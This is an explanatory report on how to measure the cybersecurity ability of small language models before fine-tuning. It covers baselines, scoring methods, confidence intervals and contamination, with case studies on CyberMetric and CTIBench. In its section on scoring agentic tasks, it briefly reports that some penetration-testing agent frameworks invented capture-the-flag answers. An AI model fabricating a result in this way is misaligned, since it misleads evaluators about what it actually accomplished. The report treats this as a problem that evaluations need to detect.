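# Measuring the cybersecurity ability of small language models before fine-tuning

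## What a baseline is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, write code and issue commands to other software. Its predictions depend on learned numbers called parameters, counted in billions (B). A small language model has few enough parameters to run on one ordinary graphics card. Security teams often take a small model that someone else has released and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from their own field.

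To tell whether fine-tuning helped, a team compares the model's score afterward with its baseline, the score it got beforehand on the same test under the same conditions. The published gain is the difference between the two, so a baseline that is too low makes the training look better than it was. Small models' baselines can easily come out too low because these models often fail for reasons that have little to do with security, such as writing a correct answer in the wrong form or losing track of a long task.

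### Small language models

Researchers set different upper limits for a "small" model. Schmidt, Kaiser and Spiekermann, in *Language Models in Cybersecurity*, classify models by the hardware they need. A large model needs a specialised card such as the NVIDIA H100, a small one runs on a consumer card such as the RTX 4070, and a "tiny" one needs no graphics card. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, count every model under 16 billion parameters (16B) as small, because that many parameters fit into 8 gigabytes of memory when each is rounded to four bits. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user, and puts the limit at about 10B as of 2025. A 14B model is therefore small under the 16B limit but not under the 10B one. The limit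 also changes over time. Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, point out that GPT-2, with 1.5B parameters, was considered a large model in 2019.

Smaller models start from lower scores. Schmidt and colleagues list results for Qwen1.5, an older model family from Alibaba, on a general leaderboard. The 1.8B version scored 9%, the 7B version 15%, the 14B version 20% and the 110B version 30%. The 110B version needed 65 gigabytes of graphics memory during the test, and the 7B version needed 11.

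Security teams accept the weaker model mainly to keep their data private. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and attackers could use its report until those weaknesses are fixed. Incident records hold personal data and company secrets. A model on the team's own machine can read all this without sending it to an outside company. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) makes this case for a Spanish-language security model of only 42 million parameters, meant for analysts who may not pass classified incident text to an outside service. On a test of short conversations, the model averaged 0.725 against 0.631 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, though its score varied by about 0.13 between training runs. On choosing the right tool, it scored 0.230 against GPT-4o's 0.615. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) notes that logs, unprotected disks and telemetry can still leak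 what a local model reads.

The other usual reason is cost, but it is weaker than it looks because hosted models can be cheap too. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) lists prices and security-test accuracy for 71 models. GPT-4o mini, a hosted model, cost $0.15 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged 87%, while the older GPT-4 cost $30 and averaged 71%. The two averages come from different sets of tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

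Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so the same prompt produces a different answer afterwards. A released model has only the knowledge from its original training, and fine-tuning can add newer or more specialised knowledge. It can also change the form of the model's answers and how often it refuses questions about attacks. Any of these changes can raise a test score, even if the model has learned nothing new about security.

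### Which untuned model to compare with

Most released models come in two versions. The developer first produces a base checkpoint, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write a second question instead of an answer, because its training text contains many lists of questions. The developer then trains this checkpoint to follow requests, producing the instruction-tuned model that most people use. A security team can start its own training from either version.

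The choice of baseline affects how much a model appears to gain from fine-tuning. Suppose a team starts from the base checkpoint, trains it on security texts and then teaches it to follow instructions. The finished model will probably score much higher than the base checkpoint, but part of that gain is ordinary instruction-following, which the developer's own instruction-tuned version already had. Comparing against that version removes this part, but it can also hide a real gain in security knowledge if the developer's instruction training was better than the team's. The cleanest control is the base checkpoint with the team's instruction training but without the security texts, which requires a second training run.

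Another possible baseline is the instruction-tuned model with a better prompt or a better harness, the software that gives the model its prompt and tools, runs its commands and records the outcome. Nordio and Lotto compared harnesses on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security contest tasks in which a solver has to find a secret string, the flag. They used Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google, without changing its parameters. In the plain set-up, the model worked on each challenge in a single session until it submitted the flag or gave up, and it solved 23%. The second set-up began the same way, but after a failure a planning copy of the model took over. The planner proposed an approach, a second copy tried it from an empty context and sent back a short summary, and the planner used the summary to choose the next approach. This set-up solved 39%. When the model instead had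 five attempts at each challenge in the plain set-up, it solved 41% at least once.

If a fine-tuned version of this model scored 45%, a figure made up here for illustration, its apparent gain would depend heavily on the row chosen as the baseline:

| Set-up of the untuned model | Score | Gain of a tuned model at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| One plain attempt | 23% | 22 points |
| Plain attempt, then planner | 39% | 6 points |
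| Best of five plain attempts | 41% | 4 points |

The right row depends on what the team wants to know. To find out what the training added, it should run both models in the same harness, with the same number of attempts. To decide whether training is worth the money, it should compare the tuned model with the best it can get from the untuned one. Published gains often measure what the training added, but readers use them to judge whether it is worth the money.

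Scores also depend partly on luck. Nordio and Lotto measured the plain set-up twice and got 23% and 25%. About 3% of the challenges were solved only with the plain set-up, even though the other set-up also starts with a plain attempt. This is probably because the same model can succeed on a task in one run and fail in another.

### Kinds of test

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of security questions, usually multiple choice, such as what a protocol does or which defence stops a given attack. It takes little compute to run, and the answers are easy to check. With four options, the chance level, or the expected score from random guessing, is 25%.

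In a structured task, the model must give one specific output in a set form. The standard example is naming a vulnerability's type from its description, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. The catalogue has hundreds of entries, so random guessing would score close to zero. Many entries are closely related, and strict marking gives no credit for choosing a related entry instead of the correct one. These tasks are rare in research on security agents. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and places only three under vulnerability classification.

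In an agentic task, the model issues a command or tool call, sees the result, and continues until it succeeds or runs out of turns. The target may be a CTF challenge or a test machine with known weaknesses. The round budget is the number of turns the harness allows before it records a failure. It is part of the test conditions because the same model can get quite different scores with 15 turns and with 60. Those were the lowest and highest limits that Happe and Cito found in their review, and only about half of the papers they reviewed stated any limit on steps or time.

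A good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of ability on the others. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 88% of multiple-choice questions about CTF techniques correctly but solved 19.5% of actual challenges. Guessing alone would score 25% on the quiz, which explains some of the gap but not most of it. A team that wants a model for hands-on work therefore needs a baseline from hands-on tasks, even if the model improves on a quiz.

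### How answers are scored

For multiple-choice questions there are two common methods, and they can give one model two different scores.

The first method compares the probabilities of the answer letters. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The harness gives the model the question and options, ends the prompt where the answer letter should come, and records whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the model's choice. This method always produces an answer, which makes it suitable for base checkpoints, and repeating it gives the same result apart from small numerical differences. It is also lenient, because it records a choice even when all four letters are very unlikely and the model might have written something else.

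The second method lets the model write freely, then uses a program to search the text for the answer. This is closer to real use. However, the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "B", "(b)", "the second option", or the text of option B without its letter, and every parser misses some of them. The problem is worst for small models, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) raises the general concern that a test has to stay valid when outputs are shorter, less fluent and more prone to failure. Some evaluators fix the answer format in advance. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, tested nine models between 135 million and 3 billion parameters on 1,085 multiple-choice items and accepted only a one-letter answer. A strict rule like this is easy to apply, but the score then depends on both the model's knowledge and its ability to follow the format.

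Under the second method, a refusal or a malformed answer normally counts as a failure because the person who asked got nothing usable. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 30 right, it scores 30% when the other 40 count as failures and 50% when the evaluator drops them. Dropping them would let a model raise its score by declining the hard questions. But when they count as failures, fine-tuning that teaches the model to give one clean letter, or to stop refusing, can raise its score sharply even if it knows no more than before. Evaluators can separate this effect from a gain in knowledge by reporting refusals and unreadable answers next to the score, or by also using the probability method to score the model before and after fine-tuning.

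Most agentic tasks are scored pass or fail. Of the 19 security benchmarks He and colleagues examined, 11 measured plain success or success within several attempts, and four gave partial credit. Under pass or fail, an agent that completes every step except submitting the flag scores zero, the same as one that never started. Automatic checking also has to be strict about the flag, because agents sometimes invent one. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 penetration-testing frameworks, and eight invented a flag on at least one challenge.

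### Floors, ceilings and contamination

A test can only show a gain if its scale has room for one. A floor effect occurs when scores are so near zero that the test cannot tell models apart. Pass-or-fail scoring makes floor effects common, since a model that goes from failing badly to nearly succeeding still scores zero. He et al. note that success rates under 10% on the most realistic penetration-testing benchmarks make agents hard to compare. A ceiling effect is the opposite, where scores crowd near the maximum. In the *From Hype to ROI* list, at least eight models average between 90% and 94% on security tests, and differences of a few points between them may reflect little more than the choice of questions.

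Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect memory rather than ability. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a comparison in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a reused, public collection and 6.3% of those in live competitions. Some of that difference could be because the live challenges were harder.

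A leak's effect on the measured gain depends on when it happened. If the original model was trained on test data, its baseline is too high and the gain from fine-tuning looks too small. If the test leaked into the fine-tuning data, the gain looks too big. This is the more likely error when a team takes its training examples from the public websites that supplied the test. Secret test sets reduce the risk, but *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) warns that even private or artificial test data are not guaranteed to be free of leaks. Happe and Cito advise test builders to randomise user names, passwords and file paths and to add marker strings that reveal a leak. Researchers often don't mention the problem. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) reviews 177 papers that use language models, of which 58 mention contamination as a threat.

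### Calculating a gain

Let s₀ be the baseline and s₁ the score after training, both as fractions. The percentage-point gain is

s₁ − s₀

and the relative gain is

(s₁ − s₀) / s₀.

A rise in score from 40% to 55% is a gain of 15 percentage points, or 37.5% in relative terms. The relative figure becomes misleading when the baseline is near zero. A rise from 2% to 6% is a relative gain of 200%, but on a 50-question test it is only two more correct answers. With a baseline of zero, the relative gain is undefined.

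On multiple-choice tests some of the baseline is guesswork. The chance-corrected score removes it:

(s − c) / (1 − c)

Here s is the observed score and c is the chance level. The result is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. With four options, 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, and 55% becomes 0.40. The improvement from 40% to 55% can therefore be correctly described as 15 percentage points, a 37.5% rise in the raw score, or a doubling of the chance-corrected score. A negative value usually means that the model gave many unreadable answers, since blind guessing should not score much below c.

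### Confidence intervals

A score from a limited number of questions is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with it, by a method whose ranges contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. For a share p of correct answers out of n questions, the Wilson interval has the limits

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%.

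If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, p = 0.40 and n = 100. Since z² is 3.84, the term z²/2n is 0.0192 and the denominator is 1.0384. The square root is 0.0500, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.0979. The limits are (0.4192 − 0.0979) / 1.0384 = 0.309 and (0.4192 + 0.0979) / 1.0384 = 0.498, so the model's true rate could be roughly 31% to 50%. After correction for chance, the range is 0.08 to 0.33, so the model may have almost no knowledge of the subject or a fair amount. With 400 correct out of 1,000, the uncorrected interval narrows to 37% to 43%.

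The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here, but it is unreliable when the observed success rate is at or near 0% or 100%. For a model that fails all five of its attempts, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%. Small agentic tests often end in all failures or all successes, so the Wilson interval is much safer for them. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a study of whether published results on AI vulnerability testing hold up, committed to Wilson intervals before its main runs began.

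A gain is the difference between two uncertain scores. If the baseline is 40 out of 100 and the tuned model gets 50, the tuned model's interval is 40% to 60%, which overlaps the baseline's. The gain could still be real, and because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can check by looking at the ones where the outcome changed. If training fixed ten answers and broke none, luck would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 500 times. If it fixed 30 and broke 20, luck would do so about one time in five. Both cases give the same totals, so a reader can't tell them apart if a paper reports only totals.

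The Wilson formula also treats every attempt as independent. Five runs on each of 15 tasks give 75 attempts, but they provide less information than one run on each of 75 different tasks, because a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again. Researchers at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have tried statistical models that estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model, using 22 large language models and three benchmarks.

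### Current practice

Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers from 2023 to May 2025, which describe 18 prototypes for attacking computer systems with language models. Five of the papers included a model with fewer than 16B parameters. The papers typically tested three models each, and at most ten. The review reports one to six runs per model, with an average of 4.6 and a median of five. However, its table lists one paper with ten runs, and the average is 4.6 only if that paper is included. Four rows of the table give no number of runs.

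Every paper reported a success rate. Six of the 18 prototypes came with a record of intermediate steps, and seven papers counted invalid commands, which would show whether a small model failed at the security task or couldn't write valid commands. Where the papers had baselines, these were human testers, conventional scanning tools or earlier prototypes. Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs of at least 32 steps each, and including one small model where feasible. But five runs are too few to distinguish a model that can't do the task from one that succeeds a third of the time, as the interval for five failures shows.

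A newer review by He and colleagues covers 81 papers up to June 2026. Its table marks at least seven language-model systems as using fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward), whereas the models in Happe and Cito's table were all ready-made. Before-and-after comparisons are thus becoming a normal part of the field, and the untuned model matters more as a baseline than it did in 2025. He and colleagues also cite a study that ran each agent 100 times on one scenario and found success rates from 25% to 85%. They present this as evidence that single runs are unreliable, but the range compares five different agents, so it does not show how much any one agent's results vary between runs.

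There is less sign of change in repetition and baselines. Of the 100 papers in the review by Nie and colleagues, which runs to March 2026, 18 measured whether results stayed stable across repeated runs, prompts or settings, and nine compared an agent with its underlying model alone. The large test by Peng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for comparison, all far too big for one ordinary graphics card. But it did include two simple baselines, general coding agents with minimal prompts, which scored 72 and 69, ahead of most of the purpose-built frameworks.

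In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide that closed in March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. *Big Enough to Break Out*, a penetration-testing study from September 2026, ran between one and five trials per condition, so it offers no statistical inferences. It tested its open-weight model only in the weaker harness and its frontier model only in the stronger one, so the results cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

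## Multiple-choice security questions for models under four billion parameters

Researchers often measure small models with CyberMetric, a set of multiple-choice questions about security. Untuned models under 4B parameters have scored from 5% to 79% on it, although random guessing would score 25%. The spread comes partly from differences in knowledge and partly from how the models write their answers. Some studies of models this size don't use such a quiz, and some have no baseline at all.

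### TinySecGPT

In *TinySecGPT*, Yang, Kang and Bu (2026) fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-2, two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with different context lengths, Google's Gemma-2b, and the 1.8B and 4B chat models from Qwen1.5. They concluded that small tuned models perform about as well as 14B models on standard security benchmarks.

The main test used 145 open-ended instructions from HackMentor, an earlier project on security models, rather than multiple-choice questions. For each instruction, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2, a larger language model, compare two models' answers and either pick the better one or declare a tie. The tuned models won or tied against the untuned Qwen1.5-14B on up to 85% of the instructions. The best of them won or tied in 90% of comparisons with SecGPT, a version of Baichuan-13B trained further on security texts.

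A win-or-tie rate is weak evidence that two models are equal. Suppose a small model wins 5% of the comparisons, ties 80% and loses 15%. Its win-or-tie rate is 85%, but the larger model's is 95%. The reported 85% is also the highest rate among the tuned models. With 145 instructions, its 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 90%.

The study also has no baseline for the small models. It compared them with larger general models, specialised security models and each other, but only after fine-tuning, so the results can't show how much the training added. Phi-3-mini did best of the six, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the top-rated model may already have been strong before the training.

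The training data were also closely related to the test. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, generated more than 10,000 training instructions from the 145 instructions later used as the test. The training set excludes those 145, and its word overlap with them stays below 0.6, where 1 means identical wording. But unlike Qwen1.5-14B, the tuned models were still trained on tasks modelled on the test.

A second experiment trained some of the models to name the attacker's tactic or technique in a passage of text. The tactics data had 26,602 examples, a tenth of them kept for testing. According to the abstract, the tuned models beat ChatGPT by 22% to 31% on tactics and by 31% to 40% on techniques, but the body of the paper gives upper limits of 34% and 43%. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative gains. ChatGPT apparently had no training on the examples, so the result suggests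 that fine-tuning a small model for a narrow labelling job can work well. It doesn't show how well the small models did before fine-tuning.

### The CyberMetric questions

*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for several of these models before fine-tuning. The team collected more than 100,000 pages of standards, research papers, books and other security documents and split the text into 8,000-token passages. GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote ten questions about each passage, with four options per question.

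This produced 11,000 questions. Falcon-180B, another language model, looked for errors and irrelevant questions, and this check eliminated 1.7%. Human reviewers removed a further 2.3%. Falcon then searched for questions that make no sense without their source, such as those that begin "According to Figure 1". GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Mistral model checked the stated answers, and human experts examined every question that these models flagged. The experts found questions with several correct options, outdated answers and mistakes in the source documents. After more than 200 hours of expert work, exactly 10,000 questions remained.

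An error that all three models missed could remain after this process. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2% to 3% of the questions still have faults, so even a model with perfect knowledge would probably score slightly below 100%.

The questions come in sets of 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000, and experts validated every answer in the two smallest sets. Thirty volunteers also took the 80-question version without outside help. Experienced volunteers averaged 72% and beginners 47%. Tihanyi and colleagues disqualified two other participants, who had no security experience but scored above 80%, because they had used GPT-3.5. Of the pair's wrong answers, 92% matched the model's.

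### Baselines on CyberMetric

Red Hat ran IBM's Granite models on all four sets. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero so that repeated runs would give the same answers. Tihanyi and colleagues had used a temperature of 1.0 and found that a model's score could change by three to four points between runs.

Granite 3.3 2B averaged almost 79%, the best result in Red Hat's group of models around 2B parameters. That average weights the 80-question and 10,000-question sets equally, and most models do better on the smaller one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, scored 92.5% on the 80 questions and 83.6% on the 10,000. Granite's score on the 10,000-question set is therefore probably a little below 79%.

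*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) reports two newer baselines, measured before the models were trained on threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). The table combines these baselines with the older results. Scores from Tihanyi and colleagues are for the 10,000-question set.

| Untuned model | Parameters | Version | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B Instruct | 2B | Instruction-tuned | about 79% (average of four sets) | Red Hat |
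| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 3B | Instruction-tuned | 77% | Alam and colleagues |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | Base | 52% | Tihanyi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4B | Base | 50% | Alam and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4B | Base | 40% | Tihanyi and colleagues |
| Gemma-2b | 2B | Base | 19% | Tihanyi and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini-4K | 3.8B | Instruction-tuned | 5% | Tihanyi and colleagues |

The table includes three of the models from TinySecGPT and the base version of a fourth. Phi-3-mini, the strongest of the six in that study, has the lowest score here.

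The 14B claim also looks doubtful against a newer model. Microsoft's 14B Phi-4 scored 91.2% on the 2,000-question set in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), about 12 points above the best untuned model in the table. The harnesses differ, so the gap is approximate, but it is far too wide to call a match. Qwen1.5-14B was easier to match, and it was already old when Yang and colleagues published their comparison in March 2026.

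The same model can have two different published baselines. On the 500-question set, Qwen1.5-7B scores 60.6% in the original CyberMetric paper and 70.1% in Red Hat's list. On the 80-question set, the older Qwen-7B scores 43.8% and 68.4%. Most of the other rows the two lists share are identical to the second decimal, so Red Hat probably copied them from a later edition of the CyberMetric results. Red Hat does not explain the changes. A team that copies its baseline from a list like this, instead of running the untuned model, could report a gain ten points too large or too small.

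### Scores below chance

Phi-3-mini answered 480 of the 10,000 questions correctly (4.8%). Tihanyi and colleagues had checked that the correct answers are spread evenly across A, B, C and D, so a model that knew nothing and always answered "A" would get about 2,500 right. Luck would rarely move that number by more than 100. A model that gave readable answers could score 480 only by repeatedly avoiding the correct option, which would be very hard to do without knowing which option it was.

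The likelier explanation is that the scoring program found no valid letter in most of the answers. Let r be the share of answers that the program could read and a the accuracy among those. The score is then

s = r × a

If Phi-3-mini's readable answers were at least as accurate as random guesses (25%), its score of 4.8% means that at most 0.048 / 0.25 = 19% of its answers were readable, and at least 81% were missing or unreadable. If its readable answers were as accurate as those of Llama 3.2 3B, about 77%, the program read only about 6% of its answers. For Gemma-2b, assuming accuracy no worse than guessing, at least 23% of answers were missing or unreadable.

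A later test supports this reading. In *AQUA-LLM* (Gungor, Sood and colleagues, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini, the next version of the same model, answered 60% of 100 CyberMetric questions correctly before any fine-tuning. The newer version may know more, but hardly enough to explain a rise from 5% to 60%.

Cersosimo separated the two causes by also reporting how often the answers had the right form. The best model in that test, a 3B Qwen model for programming, gave a valid letter every time and got 75.7% of the questions right. Several of the smallest models also almost always answered in the right form but were much less accurate, so their low scores are probably a fair measure of what they know.

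Chance accuracy also depends on the number of options. *CyberLLM-FINDS 2025* (Iyer, Bobadilla and Iyengar, 2026) reports a baseline accuracy below 20% for models under 2B. Its tasks required the model to read a description or a log entry and name the matching item in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The catalogue has hundreds of techniques, so guessing would score close to zero. A result just under 20% would therefore be well above chance, although it would be below chance on four-option questions.

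That figure is hard to use as a baseline anyway. It comes from a chart of accuracy against the number of worked examples in the prompt, and Iyer and colleagues do not name the security test they used. They fine-tuned a 2B Gemma model on 2,398 prompts and answers but left a comparison with other models for later work. Their scored evaluation uses five queries to compare ways of looking up information for the model, so it does not measure what the fine-tuning added.

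### An untuned Llama 3 at 37%

The choice between a base checkpoint and an instruction-tuned model can matter more than the security training. *Fine-tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Cybersecurity Knowledge* (Huang, 2025) started from the Llama 3 base checkpoint, which got 37% of CyberMetric questions right. This was probably the 8B version, because Tihanyi and colleagues measured 36% to 37% for that version on the two largest CyberMetric sets. An 8B model is over the 4B limit, but the choice of checkpoint can affect the baselines of smaller models in the same way.

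Huang fine-tuned the model in three ways. Updating all its parameters gave a score of 76%. LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, gave 84%. QLoRA, which does the same but rounds the frozen parameters to four bits, also gave 84%. The largest gain over the baseline was 47 points.

However, Meta also publishes an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which Tihanyi and colleagues measured at 71% on the full set. The gain over that baseline is 13 points, so Meta's general instruction training had already produced most of the improvement. The difference between 36% and 71% probably has little to do with security, because Huang's prompt asked for the answer in the form "ANSWER: X", a format that base checkpoints often fail to follow.

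Huang also reports ROUGE scores, which measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with the reference. ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences, was 0.0 for all three tuned models. Even a perfect model would score zero, because each answer is a single letter. Huang calls the result peculiar and suggests that the answers in this data set have to be exact. With one-letter answers, ROUGE-1, which counts single words, equals accuracy, and the two rows in the results agree apart from rounding.

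The same results include BLEU-4 scores of about 97. BLEU-4 compares sequences of up to four words, and a one-letter answer can't contain a four-word sequence either. The program probably compared longer texts, perhaps including the question, which would be the same on both sides. Neither measure adds information beyond the accuracy.

### Training and testing on parts of one benchmark

Huang's 84% has another weakness. Huang trained on 80% of CyberMetric and tested on the remaining 20%. No test question appeared in training, but GPT-3.5-turbo wrote about ten questions from each passage. If Huang split the questions at random, the training set included about seven other questions from the same passage as a typical test question, and some of them probably covered the same facts.

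The questions also all come from one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. If it tended to make the correct option longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones, a model could learn to pick that option without knowing the subject. An evaluator can test for this by giving the tuned model the four options without the question. A score well above 25% would mean that the options contain clues to the answer.

Gungor and colleagues used a much smaller split, with 850 CyberMetric questions for training and 150 for testing. They divided the 150 into sets of 50 and 100 and tested six models. Only Phi-3.5-mini was under 4B, and its accuracy rose from 60% to 96% on both sets. Mistral-7B went from 70% to 100% on both. The average across all six models rose from 70% to 99%.

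These tests are small, so the baselines are imprecise. A score of 70% has a 95% interval of 56% to 81% on 50 questions and 60% to 78% on 100. A perfect score on 100 questions has an interval of 96% to 100%, far enough above the interval for 70% that luck does not explain the gain. The small test would matter more when comparing two tuned models, since scores of 96% and 100% differ by only four questions. Gungor and colleagues report no intervals or repeated training runs.

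It is much harder to say what the models learned. The 850 training questions can't cover the facts behind 150 others on subjects from cryptography to disaster recovery. Yet after training on them, Mistral-7B did better than GPT-4o, which scored 89% on the full CyberMetric set in the original tests. Huang used roughly ten times as many training questions and reached only 84%. An easier selection of questions could explain some of Mistral-7B's advantage, as could near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets.

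A second experiment in the same study also suggests that fine-tuning did not mainly change what the models knew. Gungor and colleagues used a better design in this experiment, training the models on 116 general security questions and testing them on a separate collection, CyQuiz. Phi-3.5-mini's score rose from 63% to 95% on 100 questions. But 116 questions contain very little security knowledge, so the untuned model had probably been losing marks for a reason other than missing knowledge, such as the form of its answers.

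The baselines in this study may also be too low for some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70% before fine-tuning, but Red Hat lists it at 84% to 93%, depending on the question set. Those scores are above the confidence interval for 70 correct answers out of 100. From a baseline of 84%, its score of 100% after fine-tuning would be a gain of 16 points instead of 30.

A split like this can show that a training run worked and allows a fair comparison of training methods that use the same questions, but it can't show that the model would do better on another writer's questions, let alone on practical work. To test that, a team needs a second quiz that wasn't used in training, and it should run the untuned model on that quiz too.

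### Training without quiz questions

Alam and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their training data, partly to reduce overlap with CyberMetric. Their 32,000 examples require structured answers, such as the type of weakness behind a published vulnerability. They trained each model with five methods and scored every version with the same program, which treats an unreadable answer as empty.

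| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| STaR: repeated retraining on the model's own correct answers | 88.2% | 70.5% |
| DART: retraining on a fixed collection of checked answers | 42.1% | 78.2% |
| GRPO: reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| LUFFY: reinforcement learning with one worked answer per question | 56.5% | 78.5% |
| MinervaRL: GRPO plus explanations written with the answer in view | 80.0% | 78.1% |

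Both models trained on the same material. Llama, which could already follow instructions, stayed within two points of its baseline with four methods and lost 6.5 points with the fifth. The Qwen base checkpoint scored between 42% and 88%, depending on the method. Since no method included quiz questions, the best explanation is that Qwen already had much of the knowledge and some methods taught it to give an answer the program could read. A comparison with Qwen's instruction-tuned version would have settled this, but the study doesn't include one.

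MinervaRL raised Llama's score on naming the weakness type from 15% to 57%, although some of that gain may come from better formatting. A team that looked only at the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the training did almost nothing.

Training on multiple-choice questions from other sources has produced modest gains when the starting model was instruction-tuned. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to turn security web pages into about 180,000 questions. In each one, a passage is removed from a text and the model has to pick the original from a list of plausible replacements. After training on these questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained an average of 4.4 points over three security benchmarks. Lu and colleagues also calculate that Llama-Primus-Instruct, an 8B model with extensive security training, gained only 1.4 points over the instruction-tuned Llama it started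 from.

Detecting gains of this size requires a large test. A model that scores 77% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 84%, which is too wide to detect a rise of four points. On CyberMetric's 2,000-question set, the interval narrows to between 75% and 79%.

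## Foundation-Sec-8B and the Llama model it started from

Cisco's Foundation AI team released Foundation-Sec-8B in April 2025. The team made it by continued pretraining, which here meant training the base checkpoint of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on raw text about security. Most of the models in the previous section learned from questions and answers instead. The team released an instruction-tuned version in August 2025 and, in January 2026, described a version that writes out its reasoning.

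Cisco published scores for both Foundation-Sec-8B and the Llama model it started from, and at least three other groups have since tested Foundation-Sec-8B. On one benchmark, two groups' scores for the same version of the model differ by more than 28 points.

### The CTIBench tasks

Foundation-Sec-8B's clearest gains are on CTIBench, a benchmark for threat intelligence. Md Tanvirul Alam, who also led the Minerva study, published it with three colleagues in 2024. It has five tasks:

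| Task | What the model receives | What it must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A question about attack techniques, standards or regulations | One of four letters |
| Root-cause mapping | The description of a published vulnerability | The matching entry in the CWE catalogue of software flaws |
| Severity prediction | The description of a published vulnerability | Eight properties that determine its severity score |
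| Technique extraction | A description of an attack | The matching techniques in MITRE ATT&CK |
| Threat-actor attribution | A report of an attack | The group behind it |

An invented root-cause question might read:

> A photo-sharing program checks that users have logged in, but not that an album belongs to them. A user can open someone else's private album by changing the album number in the page address. Which CWE entry describes this weakness?

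The expected answer would be CWE-639 (authorization bypass through an identifier the user controls). A model that answered CWE-862 (missing authorization) would get no credit, although many analysts would call that answer reasonable.

Severity prediction is more forgiving. A standard formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), turns the eight properties into a number from 0 to 10. Cisco's team measured how far the model's number was from the official one and calculated

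score = 1 − (average deviation) / 10

If the official severity is 7.5 and the model's answer works out to 9.0, the deviation is 1.5. Scores on this scale look high even for weak models. For example, a program that always answered 7 would get at least 0.7 on every vulnerability rated between 4 and 10. CTIBench's original scoring skips unreadable answers, but Cisco's team gave them the maximum deviation of 10.

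*CTIConnect* (2025) points out that CTIBench tests models "closed-book", meaning they can't look anything up. Analysts normally have the catalogues open while they work, so part of a CTIBench score measures memory that a search tool could replace.

### The first baseline

Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe Foundation-Sec-8B's training in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*. They collected about 4 tebibytes of web data and filtered it to 25 gibibytes of text, or 5.1 billion tokens. They gave extra weight to text about attackers' tactics and techniques, which are also a main subject of CTIBench.

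Kassianik and colleagues put five worked examples before each test question to show the base checkpoints how to format their answers. For the security tests, they picked these examples at random from the benchmark. They ran every test ten times at a temperature of 0.3, with new examples each time, and averaged the results. They report that base models almost never gave a badly formatted answer in this setup. The baseline therefore avoids most of the formatting failures that probably lowered the base checkpoints' scores in the previous section.

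| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench multiple choice | 62.3% | 66.2% | +3.9 |
| CTIBench root-cause mapping | 63.0% | 72.0% | +9.0 |
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.0 |
| SecBench, English questions | 73.5% | 72.3% | −1.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.7% | 59.3% | −2.4 |

The team's table gives relative gains, so the 9-point gain on root-cause mapping appears there as 14.29%. At a temperature of zero, the two CTIBench gains were nearly unchanged, at 3.5 and 8.8 points.

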